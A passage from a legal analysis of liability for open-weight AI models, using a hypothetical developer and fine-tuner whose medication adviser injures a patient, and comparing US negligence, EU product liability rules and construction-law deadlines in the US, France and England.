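Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, is the most relevant rule for deliberate misuse. Under it, a third party's act, even a crime, does not free the defendant from liability if the likelihood of that act was one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a house-sitter who leaves the front door open cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is what made leaving it open negligent.

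Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. In 2013, North Carolina's highest court said that the owner of a legal but dangerous object is not automatically liable if someone else takes it and commits a crime with it. The two decisions are compatible, because a duty to take reasonable care is much narrower than automatic liability.

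Section 449 helps the patient only after a court has decided that Alder's release was careless because people were likely to change the model. The injury must also result from the hazard that made the release careless. If Alder's only failure was to leave cyberattack material in the training data, that failure would not make it liable for an overdose, however foreseeable the hacking was.

European strict liability raises a similar dispute. Under the Product Liability Directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, even if, according to the recitals, the third party exploited a security vulnerability. But the manufacturer is liable only if the product is defective. The patient would compare easily lost safeguards to a security vulnerability. Alder would reply that people expect an open-weight model to be modifiable, so this cannot be a defect.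 Alder's reply seems right for most open-weight models, but not for one whose safeguards are much more fragile than those of its competitors.

### The component-supplier rule

American product liability law has a separate rule for component suppliers. A company that supplies a sound component is not liable merely because another company builds it into a dangerous product. The supplier is liable if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective.

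In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold the makers of warship pumps and valves liable for asbestos in parts that other companies made. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown hazards of every product that someone might use with their own. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern may be stronger for general-purpose models because their possible uses are so varied.

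The buyer of a base model can alter it throughout, whereas a valve does much the same thing in every ship. This difference strengthens Alder's case if the original model behaved well, because the model that injured the patient is not quite the one Alder supplied. It doesn't help Alder if the flaw was there from the start. If the original model already recommended dangerous doses for people with kidney disease, the component was arguably defective.

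The EU has a comparable defence in Article 11(1)(f) of the Directive. The manufacturer of a defective component is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is due to that product's design, or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. Birch never gave Alder instructions, so Alder would have to rely on the adviser's design. It could argue that Birch chose to build a medication adviser and released it without checking whether it still refused dangerous questions.

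### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American case on a company further up an AI supply chain is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using its chatbots. She also sued Google, where Character Technologies' founders had worked on language models. Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it.

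In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed. It treated the chatbot as a product for at least some of the claims and allowed the claims against Google to continue. One of these was that Google had supplied a component and taken a substantial part in integrating it into the chatbot. At this stage a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the judge decided only that Google could be liable if Garcia proved them.

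In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so no court decided whether Google was responsible.

*Garcia* would be of limited use against Alder. Google's alleged role went well beyond publishing a model, whereas Alder had no contact with Birch and may not have known that the adviser existed. The case would be much more relevant if Alder's engineers had helped Birch with fine-tuning, or if Alder had invested in Birch and shared staff with it.

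### Benefits that the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability mainly because a developer receives only part of the value of its model. Suppose that releasing the weights earns Alder €20 million through sales of related services and is worth €200 million to the hospitals, researchers and start-ups that use them for free. Suppose also that modified versions cause €50 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. If Alder had to pay for all the harm, it would lose €30 million by releasing the model and would probably keep it private. Society would then lose a net benefit of €170 million.

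Under negligence law, Alder would owe nothing for harm that reasonable care could not have prevented, so it would still release the model. It would also have a reason to take sensible precautions, because a court could find it careless for not spending another €2 million on testing that would have prevented €10 million of harm.

Supporters of strict liability, such as the legal scholars Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, would let governments subsidise activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work for AI. Even a heavily subsidised developer would want its model to refuse to answer useful questions about safe and unsafe doses if each answer could lead to a claim. To counteract this, the subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and few governments have the expertise to design such a subsidy.

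The argument's weakness is that the benefits and the harm fall on different people. An injured patient may reasonably ask why they should bear a loss so that strangers can have free software. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the two parties and concentrates on preventing harm and preserving benefits. This approach is easier to accept in Europe, where the patient can still bring a strict liability claim against Birch, than in a country where the patient can sue only for negligence.

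Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but rejects the view, held by some people in the industry, that developers should have no liability for the misuse or modification of their models, calling it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". Courts can instead limit the duty of care in particular kinds of case, or dismiss weak claims before they reach a jury. Ramakrishnan leaves open how far they should go, so the article offers less guidance on a case like Alder's than its general argument might suggest.

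### Whether openness should bring an exemption

In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) reach the conclusion that Ramakrishnan rejects. They want governments to regulate harmful uses and think developers of open models should not be liable for downstream misuse. In their view, the company that brings a product to its users will usually be the one responsible for any harm. They also cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models would have saved consumers $25 billion in 2025.

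As an investor, a16z has an interest in cheap models that start-ups can build on without asking permission. The savings can still be real, but a start-up that relies on a free model may have too little money to compensate an injured patient. Its investors can lose only what they put in, so the patient may be left with the rest of the loss.

People without the same financial interest share some of these concerns. A 2023 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warns that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers most. It asks policymakers to consider the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. The guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that developers of closed models can cope more easily with vague standards of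 care because they keep control of their models.

Marginal risk is a useful idea, but estimates of it can go out of date quickly. In August 2025, the commentary described the advantage that the best models gave bad actors as "negligible". In April 2026, in remarks that Ramakrishnan cites, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months. The commentary's position allows for independent testing before release and a written explanation of the decision to release, and both would be valuable evidence in a negligence case.

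The most direct legal attack on an exemption comes from law professor Bryan Choi. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), he compares the exemption to charitable immunity, an old and now discredited theory that charities should not have to pay for the harm they cause. Giving something away may be generous and useful, but the giver still has to take reasonable care.

An earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), develops the comparison through donated food and blood. Under the common law, giving spoiled food away rather than selling it made no difference to liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. Choi would treat donated software similarly, and objects to making commercial users inspect everything, because software contains too many borrowed parts. One audit Choi cites found open-source code in 96% of the codebases it examined.

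Choi's example of XZ Utils also shows why such liability needs limits. One unpaid volunteer maintained this compression program, which runs on hundreds of millions of computers. Over several years, someone using a false identity gained the volunteer's trust, took control of the project and added a hidden way for attackers to get in. Another programmer happened to notice it before it spread widely. It would be harsh to make the volunteer pay for that attack. Alder, a company that could afford to train a large model, deserves much less sympathy.

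In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) would protect only genuine research. The developer would have to be a non-profit whose main purpose is science. It could release its work only to verified researchers, for non-commercial use, and under licences that require others to share their changes on the same terms. Atkinson, a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops open models, argues that difficulty is no excuse for breaking the law, and that a company that cannot correct its model after release should have considered this before releasing it.

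Atkinson's argument against special treatment is stronger than the proposed exemption. A model that only verified researchers can obtain is not open-weight in the usual sense, so the exemption would cover almost none of the releases in dispute. Much of the article concerns copyright and privacy, where the developer may have broken the law before anyone downloads the model. In safety cases, the developer may have done nothing unlawful, and the question is whether it took enough care.

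### Control and degrees of openness

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, bases each party's responsibility on what it could have done to prevent the harm (*Responsibility follows control*, 2026). Developers are responsible for training, testing and the decision to release. A website that hosts the weights should answer for its information and security checks, a company that builds a product should answer for what the product can access and do, and users should answer for deliberate misuse. Several of them may be responsible for the same accident.

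Like Zhang's test, this points mainly to Birch. But Alder controlled the decision to release, and Buytaert accepts that nobody can reverse a release. One of Buytaert's comparisons also supports some liability for other people's wrongs. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if that customer later injures someone, even though the bar no longer has control over the customer.

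The comparison also suggests a sensible limit on responsibility, because the bartender can see that the customer is drunk, whereas Alder never sees most of the people who download its model. Alder would be more like the bartender if Birch had written to say that the refusals were disappearing and Alder had told Birch not to worry.

Buytaert would block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The threshold for compensation can be lower, because a court that makes Alder pay for a careless release still leaves developers free to publish models, but the prospect of large claims could discourage some of them.

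Developers also decide how much to publish. Nobel and colleagues criticise calling a model simply open or closed, because its weights, training data, source code and operating records can each be open to a different degree. Publishing weights lets other people remove safeguards. Publishing test records helps them find flaws and choose suitable uses, but it also gives claimants evidence against the developer. If courts treated all openness alike, a developer might release the weights and keep its test results secret, which would be worse for Birch and the patient.

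To avoid this, Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts give users of open models a "duty to inquire". In a high-risk field such as medicine, a user would have to read the available documentation and public reports of vulnerabilities before and after deployment. Alder would then have a reason to publish what it knew, since a modifier that ignored a clear warning would bear more of the blame. The duty would be of little use if Alder had never run the tests. In that case, Alder should not be in a better position than a developer that looked for problems and disclosed them.

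### The Directive's exclusion of open-source software

The EU has adopted a narrow exemption. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software from the Product Liability Directive when its development or supply is not part of a commercial activity. Nobel and colleagues praise this approach for protecting non-commercial developers while holding the companies that commercialise their work responsible. To qualify, Alder would have to show that its model was free and open-source software and that the release was not commercial.

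It is uncertain whether open-weight models count as free and open-source software. Recital 14 describes such software as having source code that is openly shared and that users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, and many developers publish them without the training data or the code that produced them. Atkinson calls it "openwashing" when companies describe such models as open source, and gives Meta as the leading example. A licence that forbids medical use would also conflict with Recital 14's description, because users could not use the model freely.

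A court may not need to settle this if the release was commercial, and even a free download can be commercial. Under Recital 14, uploading software to an open repository does not in itself make it available on the market, unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. Supply is commercial under the recital if it is in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

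The harder case is a company that takes neither money nor data for the weights but expects to profit in another way. It might sell computing services to people who run the model, or hope to weaken a competitor that charges for a similar model. The recital doesn't mention these motives. American law, by comparison, counts those who give products away to promote some other commercial activity as commercial distributors. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks product liability could arguably apply to a company that releases weights for commercial advantage, but almost certainly not to one without such a motive.

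The same distinction would make sense in Europe. If Alder released its model to attract customers for its paid services, the free download was part of its business. A university that published a model as part of a research project would normally be exempt. A company's research department that publishes an experimental model with no related product is an intermediate case, and whether the company is exempt may depend on internal documents about why it published the model.

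Alder's release in January 2027 was commercial, so the exemption does not apply. If a university had released the same model, the patient could not have sued the university under the Directive, even for a flaw present from the start. Recital 15 places liability for such a flaw on the manufacturer that builds the free software into a commercial product, here Birch. The patient could still sue the university for negligence under national law.

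## How construction law limits a builder's liability in time

Even if Alder or Birch is liable for the patient's injury, the patient may sue too late. Construction law sets final deadlines for injury claims against builders, and these vary widely by state. Suppose Alder had built a clinic instead of a model in January 2027, Birch had renovated it in March 2029, and a latent defect had injured the patient in 2034. In Arkansas, the patient would be too late to sue either. In Colorado, the claim against Birch might survive, and in California, both claims might.

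### How a repose period ends a claim

The repose period for a building normally starts at substantial completion, when the owner can use the building for its purpose even if small jobs remain.

California applies both a limitation period and a repose period to property damage from latent defects. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Lantzy v. Centex Homes* (2003) that owners have three or four years from discovery to sue, depending on the legal basis of the claim, but never more than ten years from substantial completion. Suppose a builder finishes an office block in June 2020 with a hidden leak that slowly rots a beam, and the three-year period applies. An owner who discovers the rot in June 2025 can sue until June 2028. An owner who discovers it in June 2029 has only one year to sue, and one who discovers it in July 2030 cannot sue because the ten-year period has already ended.

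Judge Harrison (2025), in *Thompson Thrift Construction, Inc. v. Modus Studio, PLLC*, uses the Pantheon in Rome to explain why legislatures wanted a repose period. If the Pantheon collapsed tomorrow, Arkansas's ordinary negligence rules would give an injured person three years to sue the people who built it more than 1,900 years ago. Under the state's five-year repose period, the time to sue would have run out 1,895 years before the collapse.

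Builders and owners can still disagree about when the period starts, because that depends on when the building was substantially complete. Under Justia's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 337.15* (2023), California's ten-year period starts no later than the earliest of four events: the final public inspection, the recording of a valid notice of completion, the first use of the building, or the first anniversary of the day work stopped. Each trade also has its own completion date, so the period for suing a firm that finishes the foundations in 2020 can end two years before the period for suing a roofer who finishes in 2022.

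The start of the time limit is harder to set for designs, because an architect's plans may go unused for years while the developer looks for money and permits. Colorado Lawyer's *Construction Defect Statutes of Limitation and Repose Update* (2021) describes two possible starting points in that state, when the plans are completed and when the building is completed, and reports finding no court decision that chooses between them. Arkansas avoids part of the problem by barring any claim over plans that go unused for three years after they are received.

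### How the American limits vary

Every state except New York and Vermont has a repose period for construction, as does the District of Columbia, according to National Law Review's *Statutes of Repose* (2025). The period is four years in Tennessee. The American Institute of Architects' *Statutes of Repose* (2025) lists five years for Louisiana, six for Colorado, eight for Arizona and ten for Maryland.

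California has a much shorter period for patent defects. *Code of Civil Procedure section 337.1*, as published by Public.Law, sets the cut-off at four years from substantial completion, with one extra year to sue if someone is injured in the fourth year. The rule does not apply to a single home occupied by its owner.

The four-year limit covers both personal injury and property damage, but the ten-year limit for latent defects does not cover personal injury. In *Martinez v. Traubner*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1982, a man became paraplegic after falling from a roof he was working on. He alleged that the roof had collapsed because of a latent defect. The builder had finished the house in July 1959, almost 19 years before the fall.

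The court let the claim proceed because the legislature had deleted personal injury from the bill before passing it, although the existing four-year law for patent defects expressly mentioned injury. The judges also thought the distinction made sense because builders know their projects and can take precautions, while someone who walks onto a roof years later cannot guard against a defect that a reasonable inspection would miss.

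Arkansas does almost the reverse. Under the statute reproduced in LegalFix's *Design, planning, supervision, or observation of construction, repair, etc* (2018), owners have five years from substantial completion to sue over the building or other property, but an injured person has only four. An extension allows people injured in the third year to sue within a year of the injury. Read literally, it adds no time, because that year ends no later than the four-year period does.

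It is difficult to see why claims for personal injury should have an earlier deadline than claims for property damage. One possible explanation is that injuries long after completion are more likely to result from poor maintenance. But that would be a reason to examine the cause of each injury carefully, and only a weak reason to refuse to hear the claim.

In both states, whoever owns or occupies the building when the defect causes harm cannot rely on the repose period. An injured visitor may still have a claim against the owner after losing the claim against the builder. But that claim requires some fault on the part of the owner, who may have had no way of knowing about the defect.

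### Repairs, promises and concealment

Builders often respond to complaints by promising repairs, and owners who trust them may let the deadline pass. The owners in *Lantzy* said this happened to them. They said that windows leaked in their development of 450 houses, and that the builders tried to repair some of them and told owners not to sue. The owners of four of the houses filed their claim about ten years and nine months after the completion notices for those houses.

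The plaintiffs asked the court to pause the ten-year period during repairs. The court refused because the legislature had wanted a firm date, and an automatic pause would extend the deadline even when the repairs had not caused the late filing. In an earlier case, a pause for four months of repairs in the first year had allowed a claim that the owners filed a month late, more than nine years after the repairs. A pause could also surprise subcontractors who had made no promises and knew nothing about the repairs.

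The Supreme Court of California left owners a narrower remedy. If a builder's conduct induces an owner to wait until after the deadline, the builder may lose the right to rely on that deadline. The owners lost because they had not alleged enough to show such conduct.

The ten-year limit also does not bar claims based on wilful misconduct or fraudulent concealment. Arkansas has an exception for fraudulent concealment, which the Arkansas Court of Appeals (2010) described as the only exception outside personal injury cases. Concealment requires more than a defect that is hard to see. For example, a builder who notices a badly fixed beam and orders it plastered over to hide the bad fixing has concealed the defect, but the defect is only latent if a plasterer covers the beam in the normal course of work.

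The exception for "wilful misconduct" is vaguer. ConstructionRisk's *Recent California Decision Erodes Certainty of 10 Year Statute of Repose* (2011) complains that a 2005 appeal decision, *Acosta v. Glenfed*, broadened this exception so much that the deadline might offer builders little protection. ConstructionRisk is written for the building industry, but the concern is reasonable. If an owner can avoid the deadline just by alleging that shoddy work was deliberate, the builder still has to pay for a long lawsuit about events more than ten years old.

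### Thompson Thrift v. Modus Studio

A repose period can also determine which of several builders pays. Thompson Thrift was the main contractor for student housing in Fayetteville, Arkansas, and Modus Studio was the architect. The parties agreed that the project reached substantial completion on 14 August 2014, so the five-year period ended in August 2019.

The owner sued Thompson in July 2019, shortly before the deadline. On 14 August, exactly five years after completion, Thompson brought Modus and seven other companies into the case, arguing that they were liable to it if it was liable to the owner. The owner then dropped the lawsuit and took its claim to private arbitration. Because the lawsuit no longer contained any liability for Thompson to pass on, the court dismissed Thompson's claims in December 2020 without ruling on their merits.

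Thompson tried to bring five subcontractors into the arbitration, but four of them sued to stop it and succeeded. The owner won an award of $13,529,726 against Thompson alone, and Thompson paid. Thompson had refiled its claims against the other companies 364 days after the dismissal, more than seven years after completion.

Thompson relied on Arkansas's savings statute, which dates from at least 1838. If a claimant sues in time and the case ends without a decision, the statute allows a new lawsuit within one year. Modus replied that a repose period ends the right to sue, so Thompson had no claim for the statute to save after August 2019. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the claims against Modus.

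The appeal court reversed in April 2025. The savings statute covers claims filed within the time set by that act or "any other act", and the repose statute is such an act. Harrison gave little weight to the abstract difference between limitation and repose. As Thompson pointed out, a lawsuit filed in time must in some sense stop the repose period, or the claim could expire while the judge was still hearing it. Modus cited three decisions refusing to apply the savings statute, but those concerned special procedures, such as challenges to adoptions and elections.

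The ruling only prevents a claim that Thompson first filed on time from being lost for procedural reasons. The court did not decide whether Modus had designed anything badly.

The case also shows a weakness in giving everyone the same deadline. The owner had five years to sue, but Thompson had only a few weeks after the owner's lawsuit to identify the other companies that might be responsible. If the owner had waited until the final day, Thompson could have had no time. Arkansas reduces this problem by exempting claims made under an indemnity clause, so Thompson's claims against the other companies survived. An indemnity clause is a contractual promise to cover someone else's loss.

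Other states give the contractor more time. In California, if an owner sues a builder within the ten-year period, the builder can bring other companies into the suit after the period ends. Colorado gives the contractor 90 days after the settlement or final judgment to bring claims against other companies. These rules are fairer to the main contractor, but a subcontractor can still face a claim after the period ends.

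### France's one, two and ten years

France has held builders responsible for ten years since 1804. The original article 1792 of the Civil Code, which appears in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), made architects and contractors liable if a building wholly or partly perished because of a construction defect or even unsuitable ground. The current code gives owners three guarantees, which run from the owner's formal acceptance of the work:

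- For one year, the contractor must repair every defect that the owner reports at acceptance or in writing afterwards.
- For at least two years, equipment that workers can remove without damaging the building must function properly.
- For ten years, builders are liable for damage that threatens the building's solidity or makes it unfit for its purpose.

The ten-year guarantee is known as decennial liability. The owner, or anyone who later buys the building, does not have to prove that the builder was careless. The builder can avoid liability only by proving that the damage had an outside cause. This liability ends ten years after acceptance (French Business Law, *Article 1792-4-1 of the French Civil Code*), as do most other claims against builders and their subcontractors (French Business Law, *Article 1792-4-3 of the French Civil Code*).

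California law distinguishes defects mainly by whether an owner could have seen them, while French law distinguishes them mainly by how serious the damage is. Ajaccio (2024), in *Élément d’équipement*, describes a dispute about a heat pump that left an office uncomfortable. The damage did not qualify for the ten-year guarantee because people could still work there. Visibility still matters in France on the day the owner accepts the building, since an owner who does not object to an obvious defect then generally loses the claim for it.

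French courts make an exception for fraud. According to Thioye (2004), in *Retour sur un thème rémanent du droit de la construction*, an owner who discovers damage after the ten years can still claim by proving that the builder acted fraudulently.

### England's fifteen and thirty years

English law now allows much more time to sue over defective housing. Under section 1 of the Defective Premises Act 1972, anyone who takes on work to provide a dwelling must do it properly, with proper materials, so that the dwelling is fit to live in. Until 2022 owners had six years from completion to sue under this section, whether or not they had discovered the defect.

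On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. Combustible cladding helped it spread. Inspectors then found dangerous cladding and missing fire barriers on many other blocks, often after the six-year limit had passed. Residents of these blocks faced large repair bills and had no claim under the 1972 Act against the builders.

The Building Safety Act 2022 extended the period for bringing a claim to 15 years for claims that arise on or after 28 June 2022, and to 30 years for those that arose earlier. For example, the owners of a flat finished in June 2000 lost their claim in 2006, but the Act revived it until June 2030.

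The cutoff between the two periods produces an odd result. A builder who completed a flat on 27 June 2022 faces claims until 2052, but one who completed an identical flat two days later faces them only until 2037. The longer period made sense for old blocks with dangerous cladding, but there is less reason to apply it to flats that were almost new when the Act came into force.

To protect defendants, Parliament provided that the extension doesn't reopen claims already settled or finally decided by a court, and that a court must dismiss a revived claim if hearing it would breach the defendant's human rights. The UK Supreme Court has otherwise read the extension broadly. In *URS v BDW* (2025), a developer had repaired defective blocks that it no longer owned and sued the engineers who had designed their structure. The court held that the 30-year period can also apply to negligence and contribution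 claims that depend on whether a claim under the 1972 Act is still in time.

These periods apply to claims over dwellings that are unfit to live in. For other buildings, a negligence claim over property damage normally has a final cut-off 15 years after the careless act, but a claim for personal injury has no such cut-off. An injured person generally has three years from learning of the injury and its cause, and a judge can allow more. English law, like California's, is more generous to claims for personal injury than to claims for property damage. As in France and the American states, a builder who deliberately conceals a defect is less protected by the time limits.

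### New work on an old building

Grenfell Tower was built in the 1970s, but its dangerous cladding was added in a refurbishment that ended in 2016. Section 1 of the Defective Premises Act 1972 was badly suited to such cases because it covers building, converting or enlarging a dwelling, and most refurbishment does none of these.

The Building Safety Act therefore added section 2A. It applies when a business works on an existing building containing at least one dwelling and completes the work after 28 June 2022. The business must do the work properly, and the dwelling must be fit to live in as far as that work is concerned. It owes this duty to its customer and to everyone who has or later acquires a legal interest in a dwelling in the building. They can sue within 15 years of the work's completion.

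A renovator is liable only for its own work. A firm that replaces the windows in a block built in 1975 can be liable if the new windows let in water or spread fire, but not for weak concrete that was already there. If the firm later returns to correct that work, a new 15-year period starts for the correction only.

Many American states reach a similar result by treating substantial later work as a separate improvement with its own repose period. Colorado Lawyer discusses a case in which contractors repainted the outside of two apartment complexes as part of a renovation, and the paint peeled. An appeal court held that the repainting was itself an improvement. The state's Supreme Court later reversed the decision on other grounds but spoke favourably of the test of whether the work's result is "essential and integral" to the project's function.

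In the invented clinic, Colorado's six-year period would end in January 2033 for Alder. If Birch's renovation passes the test, Birch's period would end in March 2035. The patient could then sue only Birch in 2034, even if Alder's original work had contributed to the injury.

Routine repairs probably don't count as improvements, so claims over them are subject to other time limits, which often run from discovery, and no construction repose period cuts them off. Someone who fixes a gutter could therefore face a claim later than someone who rebuilds the whole roof. This is odd, but it follows from a statute written to protect people who construct improvements.

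French law has been less stable. From 2017 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, applied decennial liability to equipment installed in an existing building if a fault in the equipment made the whole building unfit for use. The court abandoned this rule on 21 March 2024.

In this case, a couple paid a company to fit a closed stove, called an insert, into the chimney of their house in 2012. In February 2013 a fire destroyed the house and everything in it. An appeal court found the installer and its insurer liable under the ten-year guarantee and ordered them to pay about €79,000 to the couple and €143,000 to the couple's insurer. The Court of Cassation overturned the judgment and sent the case to another appeal court.

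Under the new rule, neither the two-year nor the ten-year guarantee covers equipment added to an existing building, or installed there as a replacement, unless the equipment is a construction work in its own right. This applies however serious the damage is. The owner must instead rely on ordinary contract law and, as Ajaccio explains, prove that the installer was at fault.

The court was unusually open about its reasons. In 2017 it had wanted to simplify the law and protect owners who renovate. But it later had to limit the rule to equipment with a working function, which created more categories. After consulting insurers, builders' associations and a consumer institute, it also found that installers were no more likely than before to buy the insurance that decennial liability makes compulsory. This is evidence against assuming that a stricter rule will protect people in practice, particularly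 when the defendants are small firms.

A contractor who carries out a large renovation can still face the ten-year liability. Ajaccio (2025), in *Exclusion des éléments d’équipement à vocation professionnelle du champ de la garantie*, discusses a ruling of 25 September 2025 about an ammonia plant. A contractor had removed the heat-resistant bricks from the plant's boiler, furnaces and connecting ducts, made new ones, and laid them over several layers of mortar and concrete. Water and steam later leaked and stopped the plant. The contractor argued that the code excludes equipment used only for a business. The court held that the exclusion did not apply because the masonry was itself a construction work.

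In a second case that day, faulty connection boxes had disrupted electricity production from solar panels on a new steel roof. An appeal court had treated the panels and roof as a single construction work. The Court of Cassation told the lower courts to consider whether the panels helped to enclose or cover the building, or only produced electricity for sale. If the steel sheets alone kept out the rain, the ten-year liability would not cover the panels.

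The contrast between the stove and the bricks shows why judging renovations by their size is a problem, because a small job like fitting a stove can burn down a house. The European Commission's compute threshold for modified AI models has the same weakness. The French rule at least leaves the installer open to ordinary contract claims. These generally last five years from when the owner discovers the problem or should have discovered it, so an owner who finds a fault late may have longer to sue than under the ten-year guarantee.

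England's section 2A avoids the problem by covering small jobs as well as large ones. In all three countries, later work by another firm does not change the deadline for suing the original builder.

### Arguments over a final deadline

One reason for a deadline is insurance. Under a ten-year limit, a builder who finishes 20 buildings a year could face claims on 200 buildings at any time. Under a fifteen-year limit the number is 300, and with no limit it reaches 800 after a 40-year career. An insurer has to estimate the cost of these claims decades ahead, and building standards, prices and the law may change in that time.

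California's legislature heard such complaints in 1970. An engineer testified that an architect who had retired five years earlier was still paying for insurance to protect his estate. The engineer's own new policy gave half the previous cover at more than three times the rate. The first version of the 1971 bill proposed a six-year limit. The legislature accepted the industry's argument for a limit but extended it to ten years and excluded personal injury claims. Much of the evidence came from people who would benefit from a limit, but insurers do have difficulty pricing a risk with no end.

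Another reason for a deadline is that architects and builders don't control a building after it is finished. The AIA points out that buildings usually outlive the people who commission them, and that architects could face claims for injuries caused by poor maintenance long after they had any say in the building's upkeep. Even without a repose period, a court should reject such claims because the architect did not cause the injury. But the architect would have to pay lawyers and experts to prove it, and a fixed deadline avoids that cost.

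Evidence also disappears over time as witnesses die, firms throw away drawings, and renovations destroy the original work. In an ordinary negligence case, the owner has to prove what the builder did wrong, so missing records often protect the builder. Lost records are much more harmful to the builder under French decennial liability, where it has to prove an outside cause to avoid liability. A deadline is therefore more important under a strict rule than under one based on fault.

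The main objection is that a dangerous building is still dangerous after the deadline, but the owner, or anyone the building injures, bears the loss instead of the builder. The rule is hardest on people whose buildings have the best-hidden defects, because they had the least chance of finding them in time. It may also weaken the builder's incentive to use durable materials. If fire barriers that last 12 years are cheaper than ones that last 40, a ten-year limit gives a careless builder little reason to buy the better ones.

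Legislatures have recently moved in opposite directions. In 2023, Florida cut its repose period from ten years to seven and made it start at the earliest of several events instead of the latest. The same year, Texas cut its period from ten years to six for home builders who give buyers a written warranty covering major structural defects for at least six years. Nevada cut its period to six years in 2015 but restored the ten-year period in 2019.

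Texas's approach gives buyers a clear promise of repair in return, which may be worth more to most of them than a right to sue in the ninth year. But it does little for the minority whose houses develop serious hidden defects after the warranty ends.

England extended its limit in response to a disaster in which the old one had protected builders at the expense of residents. But reviving claims up to 30 years old is hard to reconcile with the insurance argument. A company that sold flats in 2000 set its prices and bought its insurance for a six-year risk, and it cannot now charge more for those flats. Companies that have since closed cannot pay, so the burden falls on those that survive. Parliament answered that the leaseholders, who had even less control over the cladding, should not bear the cost instead.

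The arguments for a deadline are stronger for property damage than for injuries. An owner can inspect a building before buying it, insure it against damage and pay less if it is old, but a visitor can do none of these things. California's distinction therefore seems fairer than Arkansas's, although it means the retired architect in the 1970 hearing would need insurance against injuries for as long as the buildings stand.

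## When the liability period for a model should start, restart and end

California's ten-year limit for builders does not apply to injury claims. The EU's repose period for products has no such exception, so it can bar claims by people a model injured as well as by people whose data it destroyed.

### Articles 16 and 17 of the Directive

A claim under the European Union's Directive fails once either of two deadlines has passed. Article 16 sets a three-year limitation period, which starts when the injured person knows, or should know, about the harm, the defect and whom to sue. Article 17 sets a repose period, which normally ends the right to compensation ten years after the product's release unless the injured person has already started proceedings. For a substantially modified product, the ten years run from the release of the modified version. The repose period is 25 years if the injury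 appeared too slowly for the person to sue within ten.

Suppose the patient injured in 2034 knew everything relevant by June 2035.

| Product | Release | Three years end | Ten years end | 25 years would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's base model | January 2027 | June 2038 | January 2037 | January 2052 |
| Birch's adviser | March 2029 | June 2038 | March 2039 | March 2054 |

The patient has until January 2037 to sue Alder and until June 2038 to sue Birch. The difference matters most if Birch has hidden where its adviser came from. Suppose the patient sues Birch in 2036 and learns from Birch's training records in February 2037 that the adviser was built from Alder's model. The three-year period for suing Alder may only just have begun, but the ten-year period ended a month earlier.

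Like the Californian owners who waited for repairs, claimants who negotiate risk losing their claims. Article 16 leaves in place national rules on pausing the three-year period, and German law pauses it while the parties negotiate. Article 17 has no equivalent provision, so a patient who spends 2036 discussing a settlement with Alder could lose the claim during the talks.

The 25-year period applies to latent injuries, not latent defects. If the adviser recommends a drug combination in 2034 that slowly damages the patient's kidneys, and the first symptoms appear in 2041, the longer period applies. If a hidden trigger in the model first operates in 2040 and the patient takes a lethal dose that day, the longer period does not apply, even though nobody could have sued earlier. Construction law is mainly concerned with flaws that stay hidden in the product, and the Directive gives no extra time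 for those.

Article 17 limits only claims under the Directive. National law sets the deadlines for negligence claims, and in Germany a claim for personal injury can be brought up to 30 years after the careless act. Alder could therefore still be liable after 2037, but the patient would then have to prove that Alder was careless.

### Whether Birch's release also restarts Alder's period

Article 17 does not specify which companies the new ten years apply to, and its literal wording could cover all of them. The article sets when an injured person loses the right to compensation, not when a particular company stops being liable, and the product that injured the patient is the adviser released in March 2029. On this reading, if Alder is liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, its ten years would end in March 2039. The patient could sue Alder until the three years end in June 2038,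 instead of only until January 2037.

The recitals favour a narrower reading. Recital 58 of the European Union's Directive justifies the fresh period by calling substantially modified products "essentially new". Alder's model did not become new when Birch trained a copy of it. The literal reading would also let strangers extend Alder's liability indefinitely, although Recital 57 rejects unlimited liability as unreasonable. A company that fine-tuned the 2027 weights in 2036 would expose Alder to liability until 2046, and another could do the same ten years later.

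It seems better to read the restart as exposing only Birch, and the table is based on that reading. But no court has decided the question yet, because the rules are too new.

It is also unclear whether suing the wrong company in time preserves a claim against the right one. The ten-year limit no longer applies once the injured person has sued "an economic operator" that can be liable. If the patient sues Birch in 2036 and a court finds in 2038 that the flaw came from Alder, the patient might argue that the first lawsuit also preserved the claim against Alder. The 1985 directive referred to proceedings against "the producer", and in 2009 the EU's Court of Justice generally refused to let claimants substitute a different producer after the ten years. The new wording may change that. The patient's safest course is to sue both companies before January 2037.

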